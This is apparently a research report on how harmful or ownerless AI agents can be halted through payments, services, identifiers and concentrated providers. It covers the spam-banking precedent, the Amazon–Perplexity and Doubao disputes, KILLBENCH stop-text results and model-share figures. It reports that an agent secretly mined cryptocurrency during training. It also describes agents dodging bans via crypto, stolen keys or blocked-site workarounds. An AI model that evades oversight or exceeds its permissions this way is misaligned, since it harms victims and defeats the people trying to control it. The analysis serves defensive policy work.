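The agent needs only a wallet with money in it. The protocol doesn't require it to open an account or give a name, so there may be no identified payer whom anybody could tell to stop. The facilitator can refuse to process payments from a suspicious address, but the website can use a different facilitator or none. The website can also refuse the agent, and Circle can freeze the address if the payment is in USDC.

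#### AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with more than 60 partner organizations. AP2 is mainly a way to prove that a person authorized a purchase. The user signs a digital document, called a mandate, specifying what the agent may buy and on what terms. The seller and the payment company can check the signature before accepting the order.

If the pump manufacturer used AP2 while it was still in business, its mandate might allow its agent to spend up to $5,000 on pumps before Friday. The manufacturer could withdraw its permission, and its payment company could decline the order. AP2 also works with stablecoins, including through x402, but a seller paid that way may have no bank to ask. The signature shows that someone with a certain key approved the purchase, but the seller needs another source to learn who that is.

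#### The card networks' schemes

Visa and Mastercard announced agent programs in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. The network gives the agent a token, a substitute number that keeps the cardholder's real one hidden. The token works only for that agent and can carry limits on amounts or types of shop.

These schemes identify the most parties. The issuing bank knows the cardholder, the network knows which agent has the token, and the shop's bank knows the shop. The cardholder, the issuing bank or the network can cancel the token within seconds without canceling the card. The cardholder can also dispute a payment after it has gone through.

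A self-sovereign agent has no cardholder, so it can't join a card scheme honestly. It could use a stolen card or an accomplice's, but would lose it when the bank noticed. Card schemes therefore give good control over agents that work for identified people, and mostly keep other agents out.

Whether agents mostly use cryptocurrency or centralized payment systems will affect how many of them fall outside the banks' control. According to Allen and colleagues, cryptocurrency is so far not widely used for payments in general, and its supporters have not shown with numbers that it serves agents better than centralized systems do.

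### The banks behind spam

The best precedent for stopping an automated business through its payments comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spammer needed to turn a message into a sale. They collected three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, followed the links to find the domain registrars and web hosts, and made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks received the money.

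Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. There were far more registrars and hosts, and a seller who lost one could replace it quickly and cheaply. Replacing a bank meant applying for a new merchant account, which could take days or weeks and required money up front. They suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse certain payments to the few banks involved.

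Trademark owners soon tried something similar, making test purchases and reporting the merchant accounts to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) found that banks closed many of the accounts, and that sellers of pirated software in particular struggled to keep taking cards. The complaints worked without anyone finding the spammers or their servers.

The drawing agent is in much the same position if it sells to ordinary people who pay by card. It needs a merchant account, or a marketplace that has one, and either is harder to replace than a domain name. Payment companies can act on a complaint about what the agent sells without knowing that the seller is an agent.

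But spammers' main costs were small, and cutting off their sales took away their reason to continue. An agent may have some other goal and need money only to keep running. If it costs $30 a day to run, it can keep going on an income no spammer would have bothered with.

### When an agent never uses a bank

Suppose the drawing agent accepts only cryptocurrency, keeps its own keys and buys its model and server from companies that accept the same coins. It has no merchant account to lose and never uses an exchange. Levchenko and colleagues' result no longer applies directly, because there is no bank to complain to.

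An agent that pays in cryptocurrency, without using an exchange or a bank, may still be exposed to one through its suppliers. The server company needs both because it has to pay for electricity and staff, mostly in ordinary money. An exchange that recognizes the agent's coins can refuse them or ask the server company where they came from. That gives the company a reason to drop the agent as a customer, though by then the agent has already used the computing it paid for. Mixers make the coins harder to recognize.

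Avoiding ordinary money also limits who can hire the agent, because most people who want a technical drawing don't pay in bitcoin. The agent may do better selling to other agents or trading cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels expect the growing use of stablecoins to further reduce the need for off-ramps. But if the agent accepts stablecoins to reach more customers, the issuers can again freeze its money.

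### When an agent steals its computing

Payment controls are least effective against an agent that doesn't pay for its own computing. If it runs on someone else's servers and uses a stolen API key, the victims pay those bills, so C_inf and C_cloud in the break-even condition fall almost to zero. The $6.74 that the developer's agent took 41 days to earn could then be enough to break even.

Stolen computing can also produce income without a client or marketplace. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain network in return for new coins, while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. According to Marino and Juels, the agent had opened hidden network connections to do this, and nobody had told it to.

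Banks and exchanges can do little about an agent that mines bitcoin on hijacked machines until somebody tries to spend the coins, and the agent may not need to buy anything. The owner of the machines can still stop it, and may notice it from an unexpected bill or from processors running at full speed overnight. If the agent uses a stolen key, the key's owner can revoke it. To do anything beyond mining, the agent has to use websites and accounts whose operators can turn it away.

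## The services that agents act on

A counterparty service is the bank, website, shop or other system on which an agent's action takes effect. A transfer happens when a bank changes its ledger, a post appears when a website publishes it, and a login works when a server accepts the password. Similarly, the dishonest pump dealer's purchasing agent can send a thousand orders, but each is only a message until a manufacturer's ordering system records it.

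The operator of a service that an agent deals with can refuse the agent even if every other control point has failed. The dealer might run an open-weight model on a computer in a garage, keep the agent's keys in a TEE and pay its bills in bitcoin. The manufacturer can still choose which orders to accept without knowing where the agent runs or asking anyone else for help.

A service that refuses an agent's request blocks that action but doesn't halt the agent. An agent refused by one pump manufacturer can send the same order to another within a second, so every seller would have to refuse it to keep it from buying pumps.

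A service may also accept requests that its owner would have refused. OpenAI's July agents got into Hugging Face's servers because the stolen credentials were valid. The value of this control point therefore depends on how well a service can distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones.

### Checks before an action takes effect

Most of the available checks are older than AI agents. A manufacturer could use four of them against the dealer:

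| Check | How the manufacturer might use it | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | It asks for company registration papers and a credit record | A stolen account, or a real company with a dishonest owner |
| Rate limit | It gives new customers at most $5,000 of credit a month | Many accounts |
| Hold | It ships large orders only after three days | A fraud that nobody notices in three days |
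| Human confirmation | It phones the customer's office about unusual orders | An accomplice, or somebody who says yes without checking |

The checks depend on one another. A daily transfer limit, for example, is only as effective as the check on who opens or controls an account. If a bank limits transfers to $2,000 a day per account, an agent needs 50 days to move $100,000 out of one account but only one day to move it out of 50.

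Holds on transactions remove an agent's speed advantage. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to three extra working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In that time, a person can phone the account holder.

Human confirmation works best on a separate device. European Union rules require two kinds of proof of identity for most online payments, such as a password and a phone. They also tie the approval to one amount and payee, so an agent can't reuse it for a larger transfer. But if the agent also controls the phone, it may be able to approve the payment itself.

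A service can run all of these checks without knowing whether its customer is an agent. It has to recognize agents if it wants to keep them out or apply different rules to them than to people.

### What a signed request proves

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent identify itself to a website. Engineers at Google and the network company Cloudflare drafted it, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. It works as follows:

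1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed path on its web domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the website's name and expires after a set time, so a thief who copies it can't use it on another site or long afterward.
3. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

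In August 2025 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced a category called signed agents. Early members included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Website owners who use Cloudflare can let these agents in or keep them out.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key made this request to this website recently. It doesn't identify the user who gave the agent its task or show whether the task is legitimate. If the dealer sent fraudulent orders through ChatGPT agent, the manufacturer would learn only that they came from OpenAI's service. It could block everyone who uses that agent, or ask OpenAI to find the customer.

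A signature also makes the agent dependent on its operator's domain name. If a registrar suspends the domain, websites can no longer fetch the public key, and they will reject the signatures once their saved copies of the key expire.

### Agents that look like people

An agent can leave its requests unsigned, and a website can't infer much from a missing signature because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. If the agent works through an ordinary browser on its owner's computer, its requests also look much like the owner's.

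A website can try to recognize automation from the browser's technical details and the visitor's behavior. Venugopalan and colleagues measured how often this fails in *FP-Inconsistent* (2024). They set up a website with two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD, and bought visits from 20 services that sell supposedly undetectable traffic. Of about half a million requests, 52.93% got past DataDome and 44.56% got past BotD. The researchers' additional checks cut both rates by a little less than half.

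Services can't rely on image puzzles to keep agents out. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program that solved all the Google image puzzles it encountered, while earlier programs solved around 70%.

Neither study tested agents like today's. The purchased visits came from simpler bots, and an agent that reads pages and clicks through a real browser is probably harder to detect. But besides the visit itself, a shop or bank can check the account's history and the delivery address, and it can refuse a suspicious order without deciding whether a person or a program placed it.

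### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-documented attempt to keep an agent out of a large service is Amazon's effort to block Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can find and buy products for the user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarizes Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the barrier. In September Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that Comet was not authorized, and on November 4 it sued.

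Amazon argues that an agent must identify itself and that a shop may turn it away. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent has the same permissions as its user. Perplexity also said that customers' login details stay on their own computers (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

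#### The appeals court's reasoning

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit canceled the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with the next step, such as which button to press. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

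The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because in the court's words it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent.

The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and the court notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but thinks Perplexity may still face other claims. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the piece, sees a conflict between websites' need to fend off hostile visitors and their tendency to claim more control than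 they should have.

Amazon asked the judges to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and must be able to set the terms of agents' access. The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

#### The move to contract law

Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on what Perplexity's servers do.

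Amazon started blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon customers who used Muse to shop then saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the terms they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). That probably makes it easier to recognize than Comet, whose requests come from shoppers' own machines. Running Muse this way may also weaken Meta's legal position, since WSGR Data Advisor advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use.

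Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. TechSpot notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at ads. The company has its own shopping assistants as well.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to block a well-made agent. Even Amazon, one of the world's largest technology companies, blocked Comet for only about a day, if its complaint is accurate. It then sued to make Perplexity restrain the agent. This was possible because Perplexity is a known company whose servers direct Comet's every step. If Amazon's customers had run open-source agents on their own computers, it would have had nobody comparable to sue, though it could still have closed their accounts.

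### Chinese apps against the Doubao phone assistant

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has had a similar dispute with many more services at once. Its Doubao phone assistant reads the screen and taps buttons in other companies' apps, so it can order a drink or a taxi without those companies building anything for it.

A preview version of Doubao, an agent that operates phone apps, went on sale on December 1, 2025, on the M153, a phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026) describes what followed. From December 2, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged out some people who had let Doubao operate it. On December 3, Doubao stopped operating WeChat. WeChat said it had done nothing special and that its existing security controls may have been triggered. Users then had trouble logging in to other apps, including the shopping app Taobao, and some banking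 apps displayed warnings. On December 5, Doubao cut back its automation of finance and games and proposed writing rules with the app companies.

The consumer version launched with such rules on September 14, 2026. ByteDance's protocol, SAEP, lets a developer refuse automation for a whole app, certain pages or certain kinds of action. Developers had 30 days to respond before ByteDance began opening other apps to the assistant, and they can still refuse later.

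On October 14 ByteDance published a list of 151 apps that had refused to connect to its Doubao phone assistant. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* counts 65 apps from Tencent and its affiliates, 23 from Alibaba's group (including the payment app Alipay), 14 from the video company Kuaishou's group and 11 from the delivery company Meituan's group. Several banks also refused, as did the AI companies DeepSeek and Kimi. By October 19 the total was 155, according to FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026).

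People can still use all these apps by hand on a Doubao phone. If they ask the assistant to act in one, it leaves those steps to them. The assistant keeps running and can still work in apps whose developers haven't refused it.

#### Why the apps refused

A manager at a bank in eastern China told reporters that the bank worried about the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear responsibility for mistakes. An assistant that captures the screen may also pick up private messages on it. Liu Xingliang, who heads the internet research institute DCCI, pointed out that people can usually repeat an ordinary tap that goes wrong but often can't reverse a transfer or a share purchase. The bank manager wanted common standards for such assistants and a requirement that a person confirm whenever an agent moves money.

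Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance. They gave no reasons, but 符 points out that both are building their own agents. If shoppers ask Doubao to find the best phone, Taobao may still make the sale but loses the chance to decide what they see first. In June, WeChat began letting developers make their services inside WeChat available to AI. Tencent is also working with phone makers such as Honor on agent-to-agent connections, which let a phone's assistant use some WeChat functions with permission. Even when agents communicate directly, Tencent decides what they can do in WeChat.

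The refusals work mainly because ByteDance's own assistant checks the list and doesn't touch those apps. Someone else's agent could ignore the list, and the app companies would then have to rely on their own security controls, as WeChat seems to have done in December. Those controls can also affect customers. In September, the game Honor of Kings stopped some owners of the new phone from logging in or forced them offline (吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*).

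### Can a website make an agent stop?

Agents read the pages they visit and sometimes obey instructions they find there. Criminals exploit this to hijack agents, and a website could try to use the same weakness to stop a harmful one. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested this with KILLBENCH, a set of 550 requests for harmful web tasks, including harassment, spreading misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws. All the tasks took place on website copies that the researchers controlled.

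The researchers ran the tasks with four models: Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, and the open-weight Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. Some agents could see images as well as text, and some had instructions to ignore any message telling them to stop. The researchers also tested an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5, whose training to refuse harmful requests had been removed.

The second page each agent visited contained a text meant to stop it. This was a direct command, a legal warning, a computer-optimized string of characters, or AutoGuard, a message that an automated search had selected because it led models to conclude that their task was wrong.

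The main score leaves out agents that refused the task before they saw the text. If 20 agents out of 100 refuse at the start and 40 more stop as soon as they read the text, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Across all models and types of agent, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the direct command 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimized string 3.7%.

The results behind these averages vary widely. AutoGuard stopped up to 98.11% of the agents using Grok-4.3 with images, but the average over all four texts was only 8.9% for Gemma4. When agents had instructions to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4%. On the uncensored model, AutoGuard still stopped 39.47%, while the legal warning stopped almost none.

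#### The cost to honest agents

Lee and colleagues then showed the same texts to agents doing 250 harmless tasks with GPT-5.2:

| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimized string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

If 10,000 agents visited a shop and 100 of them were malicious, AutoGuard would, at these rates, stop about 50 of the malicious agents and prevent about 5,600 honest ones from finishing tasks they would otherwise have completed. A shop that wants no agents at all might not mind stopping the honest ones. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as payment, account settings and bulk download pages.

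Stopping texts are the only measure in this section that can end an agent's work rather than just block an action. But the agent stops only if its model follows the text, and its operator can restart it with instructions to ignore the text. KILLBENCH also ensured that every agent received the text, which a real website can't do, and Lee and colleagues ran each test only once.

Better security may also weaken this method. AI companies train their models to ignore instructions from web pages because criminals use such instructions to hijack legitimate agents. A model that learns this well will presumably also ignore a website's request to stop. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3 are no longer the best models, so current ones may already respond differently.

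### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A service dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

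Later work connects the identifier to the legal identity of a person or company, who can then be held responsible for the agent's actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do it by extending the standards behind "log in with" buttons. The agent would carry three credentials, one for the user, one for the agent and one stating what the user has allowed the agent to do.

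As with an AP2 mandate, the pump manufacturer could check that an order stayed within the agent's limit. It would also learn which company had authorized the agent, so it would know whom to sue if nobody paid.

The obvious objection to registration is that only honest operators will register their agents. A dishonest operator would leave out the identifier, and an agent with no owner has nobody to register it. The policy writer Dean Ball has made a separate proposal to deal with ownerless agents.

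Supporters can reply that services don't need the dealer's cooperation, because they can refuse any agent without an identifier. Banks already treat people this way, so a criminal who won't show a passport can't open an account.

This reply is convincing for services that deal only with software. A manufacturer that takes orders over A2A expects no human visitors at that address, so it can reject every unidentified request without turning away a person. The reply is weaker for a public website, where the dealer's agent can use the pages meant for people. To prevent this, the site's operator would have to ask human visitors for proof as well.

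*Personhood Credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a proof that reveals less than a passport. A trusted organization would give each person one credential, which they could use to show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. But people could lend or sell their credentials to agents, and those who couldn't get one might lose access to the site. A bank might accept shutting some people out to protect transfers, but a news site probably wouldn't ask every reader for a credential.

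An agent that steals an honest company's credentials will also pass the identifier check until the company notices and cancels them. Even so, the service has somebody to notify, which it wouldn't if the agent were anonymous.

### When the other side doesn't refuse

All these measures fail if the counterparty is unwilling or unable to refuse. Some services are merely careless. A manufacturer that ships pumps on credit to anyone who asks will lose money and probably learn from it. A company that lets fraudsters send messages through its servers has less reason to change, because the recipients bear the loss.

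Other services, like the registrar Trustname, want an agent's business no matter what the agent does. A harmful agent needs only one such supplier for each kind of service, even if a hundred others refuse it. Someone must then act against that supplier, which can take months.

The counterparty may also be an agent. If a seller's agent can accept orders by itself, a buyer may be able to talk it into terms its owner would not have approved. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give some items away. Current models are more capable, but it is still safer for a seller to enforce its price and credit limits with ordinary software that doesn't negotiate. If both agents work for the same criminal, however, they can agree to any terms.

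A smart contract checks only what its code specifies, usually that the signature is valid, the account holds enough coins and the conditions are met. If the dealer's agent has the key, the contract treats the agent's signature like anyone else's. No employee reviews the request, and nobody can refuse it unless the developers built in a way to pause the contract. However, a stablecoin's issuer can still freeze its own tokens.

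An agent that only trades coins through smart contracts could therefore avoid most of these refusals. But to buy pumps, it still needs a seller who will accept its coins and a courier who will deliver the pumps.

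## How concentrated agent traffic is

Officials would find it easier to approach one company that most agents rely on, such as a large model provider, than to persuade every seller to refuse a harmful agent. The more concentrated a market is, meaning the larger the share supplied by a few companies, the fewer companies have to cooperate for a refusal to reach most agents.

Spammers were vulnerable because a few banks handled most of their sales and a bank took a long time to replace. If they could have replaced one within an hour, the concentration of sales in a few banks would have been little help in stopping them.

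Suppose 1,000 agents are running. Provider A supplies the model for 650 of them, and 600 of those have a backup that takes over within an hour. Provider B supplies 100, and none has a backup. If A refuses to serve its agents, 650 stop, but only 50 are still stopped an hour later. If B refuses, 100 stop and stay stopped until their operators find another model. Although B has the smaller share, it halts twice as many agents for more than an hour.

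### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share, written as a fraction. If three hosting companies have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The HHI is 0.10 for ten equal companies and 1 for a single company. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the 60% company accounts for most of the 0.46.

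The index is also the chance that two customers picked at random use the same company, if the same customer can be picked twice. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. For an index of 0.46, that is about 2.2 companies.

The 2010 US merger guidelines classified a market as highly concentrated if its HHI was above 0.25, and the 2023 version lowered the threshold to 0.18. Regulators chose these thresholds to judge whether a merger might harm competition, so they are only a rough guide to how easily someone could halt agents. The HHI also doesn't measure how long customers need to switch providers, which could be a minute in one market and a month in another with the same HHI.

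### Remote tools behind Cloudflare

The clearest published HHI for agents concerns remote MCP servers, the tools that agents reach over the internet. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 of them: all 29 remote servers in the official MCP Registry and 150 from Smithery, the larger commercial catalogue. Sohail chose the Smithery servers in three groups of 50, from the most popular to the obscure.

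Only 76 of the 179 servers could be reached. Sohail looked up which network each server's IP address belonged to and found 65 of the 76, or 85.5%, on Cloudflare's. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was 0.736, which is about as concentrated as a market with 1.4 equal-sized companies.

Much of this result comes from the choice of servers. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76, and all 56 used addresses under run.tools, a domain that Smithery runs. None of the 20 servers from the official registry did. If all 56 Smithery servers are behind Cloudflare, as the totals imply, it is possible to recompute the index for the official registry alone:

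| Network | All 76 servers | The 20 from the official registry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 | 9 |
| Google Cloud | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon Web Services | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 1 | 1 |
| Two other networks | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| HHI | 0.736 | 0.275 |

For the 20 servers, the sum is (81 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 400 = 0.275. Cloudflare is still the largest network, but its share falls from 85.5% to 45%.

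Twenty servers are too few to measure concentration precisely. The HHI would be 0.235 if two of Cloudflare's nine servers had been at Google, and 0.355 if two of Google's three had been at Cloudflare. Small samples also push the HHI up a little. The chance that two different servers out of the 20 share a network is about 0.24, which is a fairer estimate of concentration in the wider group they came from.

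That wider group is much bigger than either catalogue suggests. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers, about 100 times as many as Sohail reached. Their count is also approximate, because they treated each combination of address and port as one server. Several servers that share a Cloudflare address may therefore count as one. Duplicates, such as extra copies of the same service, raise the count instead, and they made up 387 of the 1,118 servers the team examined more closely.

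Sohail may also have collected the data later than June 2025, the date given in the study. The official registry opened to the public as a preview that September, and the study cites a 2026 version of the scanner it used. Either way, the study describes the field at one point in time, and the field has changed quickly since.

#### What Cloudflare could stop

A server with a Cloudflare address may not run on Cloudflare's machines. Many website owners use Cloudflare as a go-between that receives visitors' requests, filters out attacks and forwards the rest to a machine at another company. Cloudflare also runs some customers' programs on its own machines, and an address lookup returns the same result in both cases.

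If Cloudflare only forwards requests to a tool and begins refusing them, the tool's owner can edit the domain's DNS record to point directly at the machine running the tool. Agents will reach it again as soon as their resolvers drop the old answer. If the tool runs on Cloudflare's machines, the owner has to move it, which takes longer, especially if the owner wrote it for Cloudflare's system.

Smithery may have the stronger position over its 56 servers. It controls their shared domain and centrally manages the login that 53 of them required. It could lock an agent out of all 53 by canceling one account. Of the 20 servers outside Smithery, ten required a login and seven let anyone list their tools.

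Logins are rarer across the internet as a whole. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of the servers they studied, or about 41%, offered tools without a login. The operator of such a server has no account to cancel if one agent misbehaves.

These counts also weight every server equally, whether a million agents use it every hour or nobody has used it since its developer tested it. The share of tool calls that passes through Cloudflare could therefore be well above or below its share of servers.

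### Whose models do the work

Usage figures are better for models because routing services publish data on the traffic they handle. One of the largest sources is Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies. Its AI Gateway forwards requests from both ordinary apps and agents to many model providers. Agents accounted for 59% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

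Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports the August figures. Together they show a rapid move to open-weight models:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
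|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

On October 19, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time.

Open-weight models' share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens because they are cheap. In June, proprietary models accounted for 71% of tokens and about 96% of spending, so a proprietary token cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one. By August, it cost about eight times as much. Kitson (2026) also reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price of a token on the service fell 23.2% that month.

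Vercel calculates spending from published list prices, not from what customers paid. It also warns that it may revise earlier months, so small month-to-month changes may not be real.

#### Tokens, money and teams

The July figures give an HHI by tokens of roughly 0.18 to 0.20. Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%, and the squares of these shares add up to about 0.18. Google ranked fourth, so every other company had a smaller share, and together the others can't have added more than about 0.02.

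By spending, the market was far more concentrated. Anthropic alone had 65.1%, which already contributes 0.42 to the index.

Counting customers gives a different result again. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) ranks models by how many teams used them as their main model between mid-August and mid-November. Five of the top nine are Anthropic models, and those five together were the main models of 24.2% of teams. The top model, Jev, was the main model for 12.2% of teams, and 19% used it at least occasionally.

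Anthropic's share of one routing service ranges from about a quarter to about two-thirds, depending on the measure. None of these figures is a share of agents. One coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a simple shopping agent uses in a month. For halting agents, the share of teams is probably the best guide to how many separate operators a refusal would reach.

Spending gives some idea of which work needs the most capable models. In July, Anthropic took more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens. Customers presumably had a reason to pay Anthropic when they could use DeepSeek for a fraction of the price. If Anthropic refused to serve them, many would find a substitute, but it might be worse at the job.

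#### A model's developer and its host

The developer of a proprietary model can refuse all the traffic in its share, except what its cloud partners handle. An open-weight model's share may also include traffic to copies that other companies host, which the developer can't refuse.

Vercel's totals for June and July avoid part of this problem because they count only four open-weight developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek could therefore have refused the quarter of July's tokens that Vercel credits to it, but its customers could have sent their requests to another host running the same model. An Anthropic customer who loses Fable 5.2 can get the same model elsewhere only if one of Anthropic's cloud partners will still supply it.

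All four of these developers are Chinese, so an American court would have little direct power to make one of them, such as DeepSeek, drop a customer. But the court could order Vercel, an American company, to stop forwarding that customer's requests.

### Why two routing services gave such different figures

*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, June 2, 2026) found that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens from named models on OpenRouter in the latest week. Vercel's figure for June was 29%.

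Vercel and OpenRouter have different customers. Vercel's figures describe apps and agents that companies have put into regular use, and only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June. OpenRouter attracts developers who, as Tunguz puts it, can switch quickly and compare prices daily. They are more likely to try a cheap new model the week it comes out.

The services also count differently. Vercel's 29% leaves out open-weight models from developers other than the four, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, as well as copies that other companies host. Vercel calls the figure conservative. The OpenRouter figure covers every named model that Tunguz could classify as open or closed, but not traffic without a model name. Vercel's totals don't show how much of the 40-point gap comes from differences in customers and how much from differences in counting.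 By October, heise online's figure for Vercel was about as high as Tunguz's for OpenRouter.

OpenRouter is an important control point. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimates that it handles about 250 trillion tokens a month. He also estimates that Chinese open-weight models make up more than half of its usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025. Asplund relays a report that the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for roughly $10 billion. The purchase would let one company refuse both an agent's model requests and its card payments.

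Every token in the Vercel and OpenRouter figures passed through a routing service and then through a company that ran the model, and either could have refused it. A high share for open-weight models therefore doesn't mean that most of this traffic has escaped control.

### How easily customers switch

In the same Vercel data, thousands of teams used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four of these teams moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Vercel describes switching as "a one-line change".

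Market share figures can therefore become outdated within weeks. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. In July, 81% of tokens came from models that had not been on the service six months earlier. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that a model on Vercel now has a half-life of six weeks. An official who identified the three most important providers in April and negotiated an agreement with them over the summer could have found in July that much of the traffic had moved to other providers.

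These customers mostly changed models by choice and could test the new one first. An agent whose provider suddenly refuses to serve it has less time to test a replacement. But Vercel found that its high-volume customers sent work to more than 30 models on average, which suggests that many operators already have substitutes ready.

The June suspension of Fable 5 offers a little evidence about forced switching. Vercel found that daily usage returned almost exactly to its earlier level when the model came back, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. This suggests that many of the original users had switched to something else and stayed with it. However, they had used the model for only a few days before the suspension, so they had little to give up.

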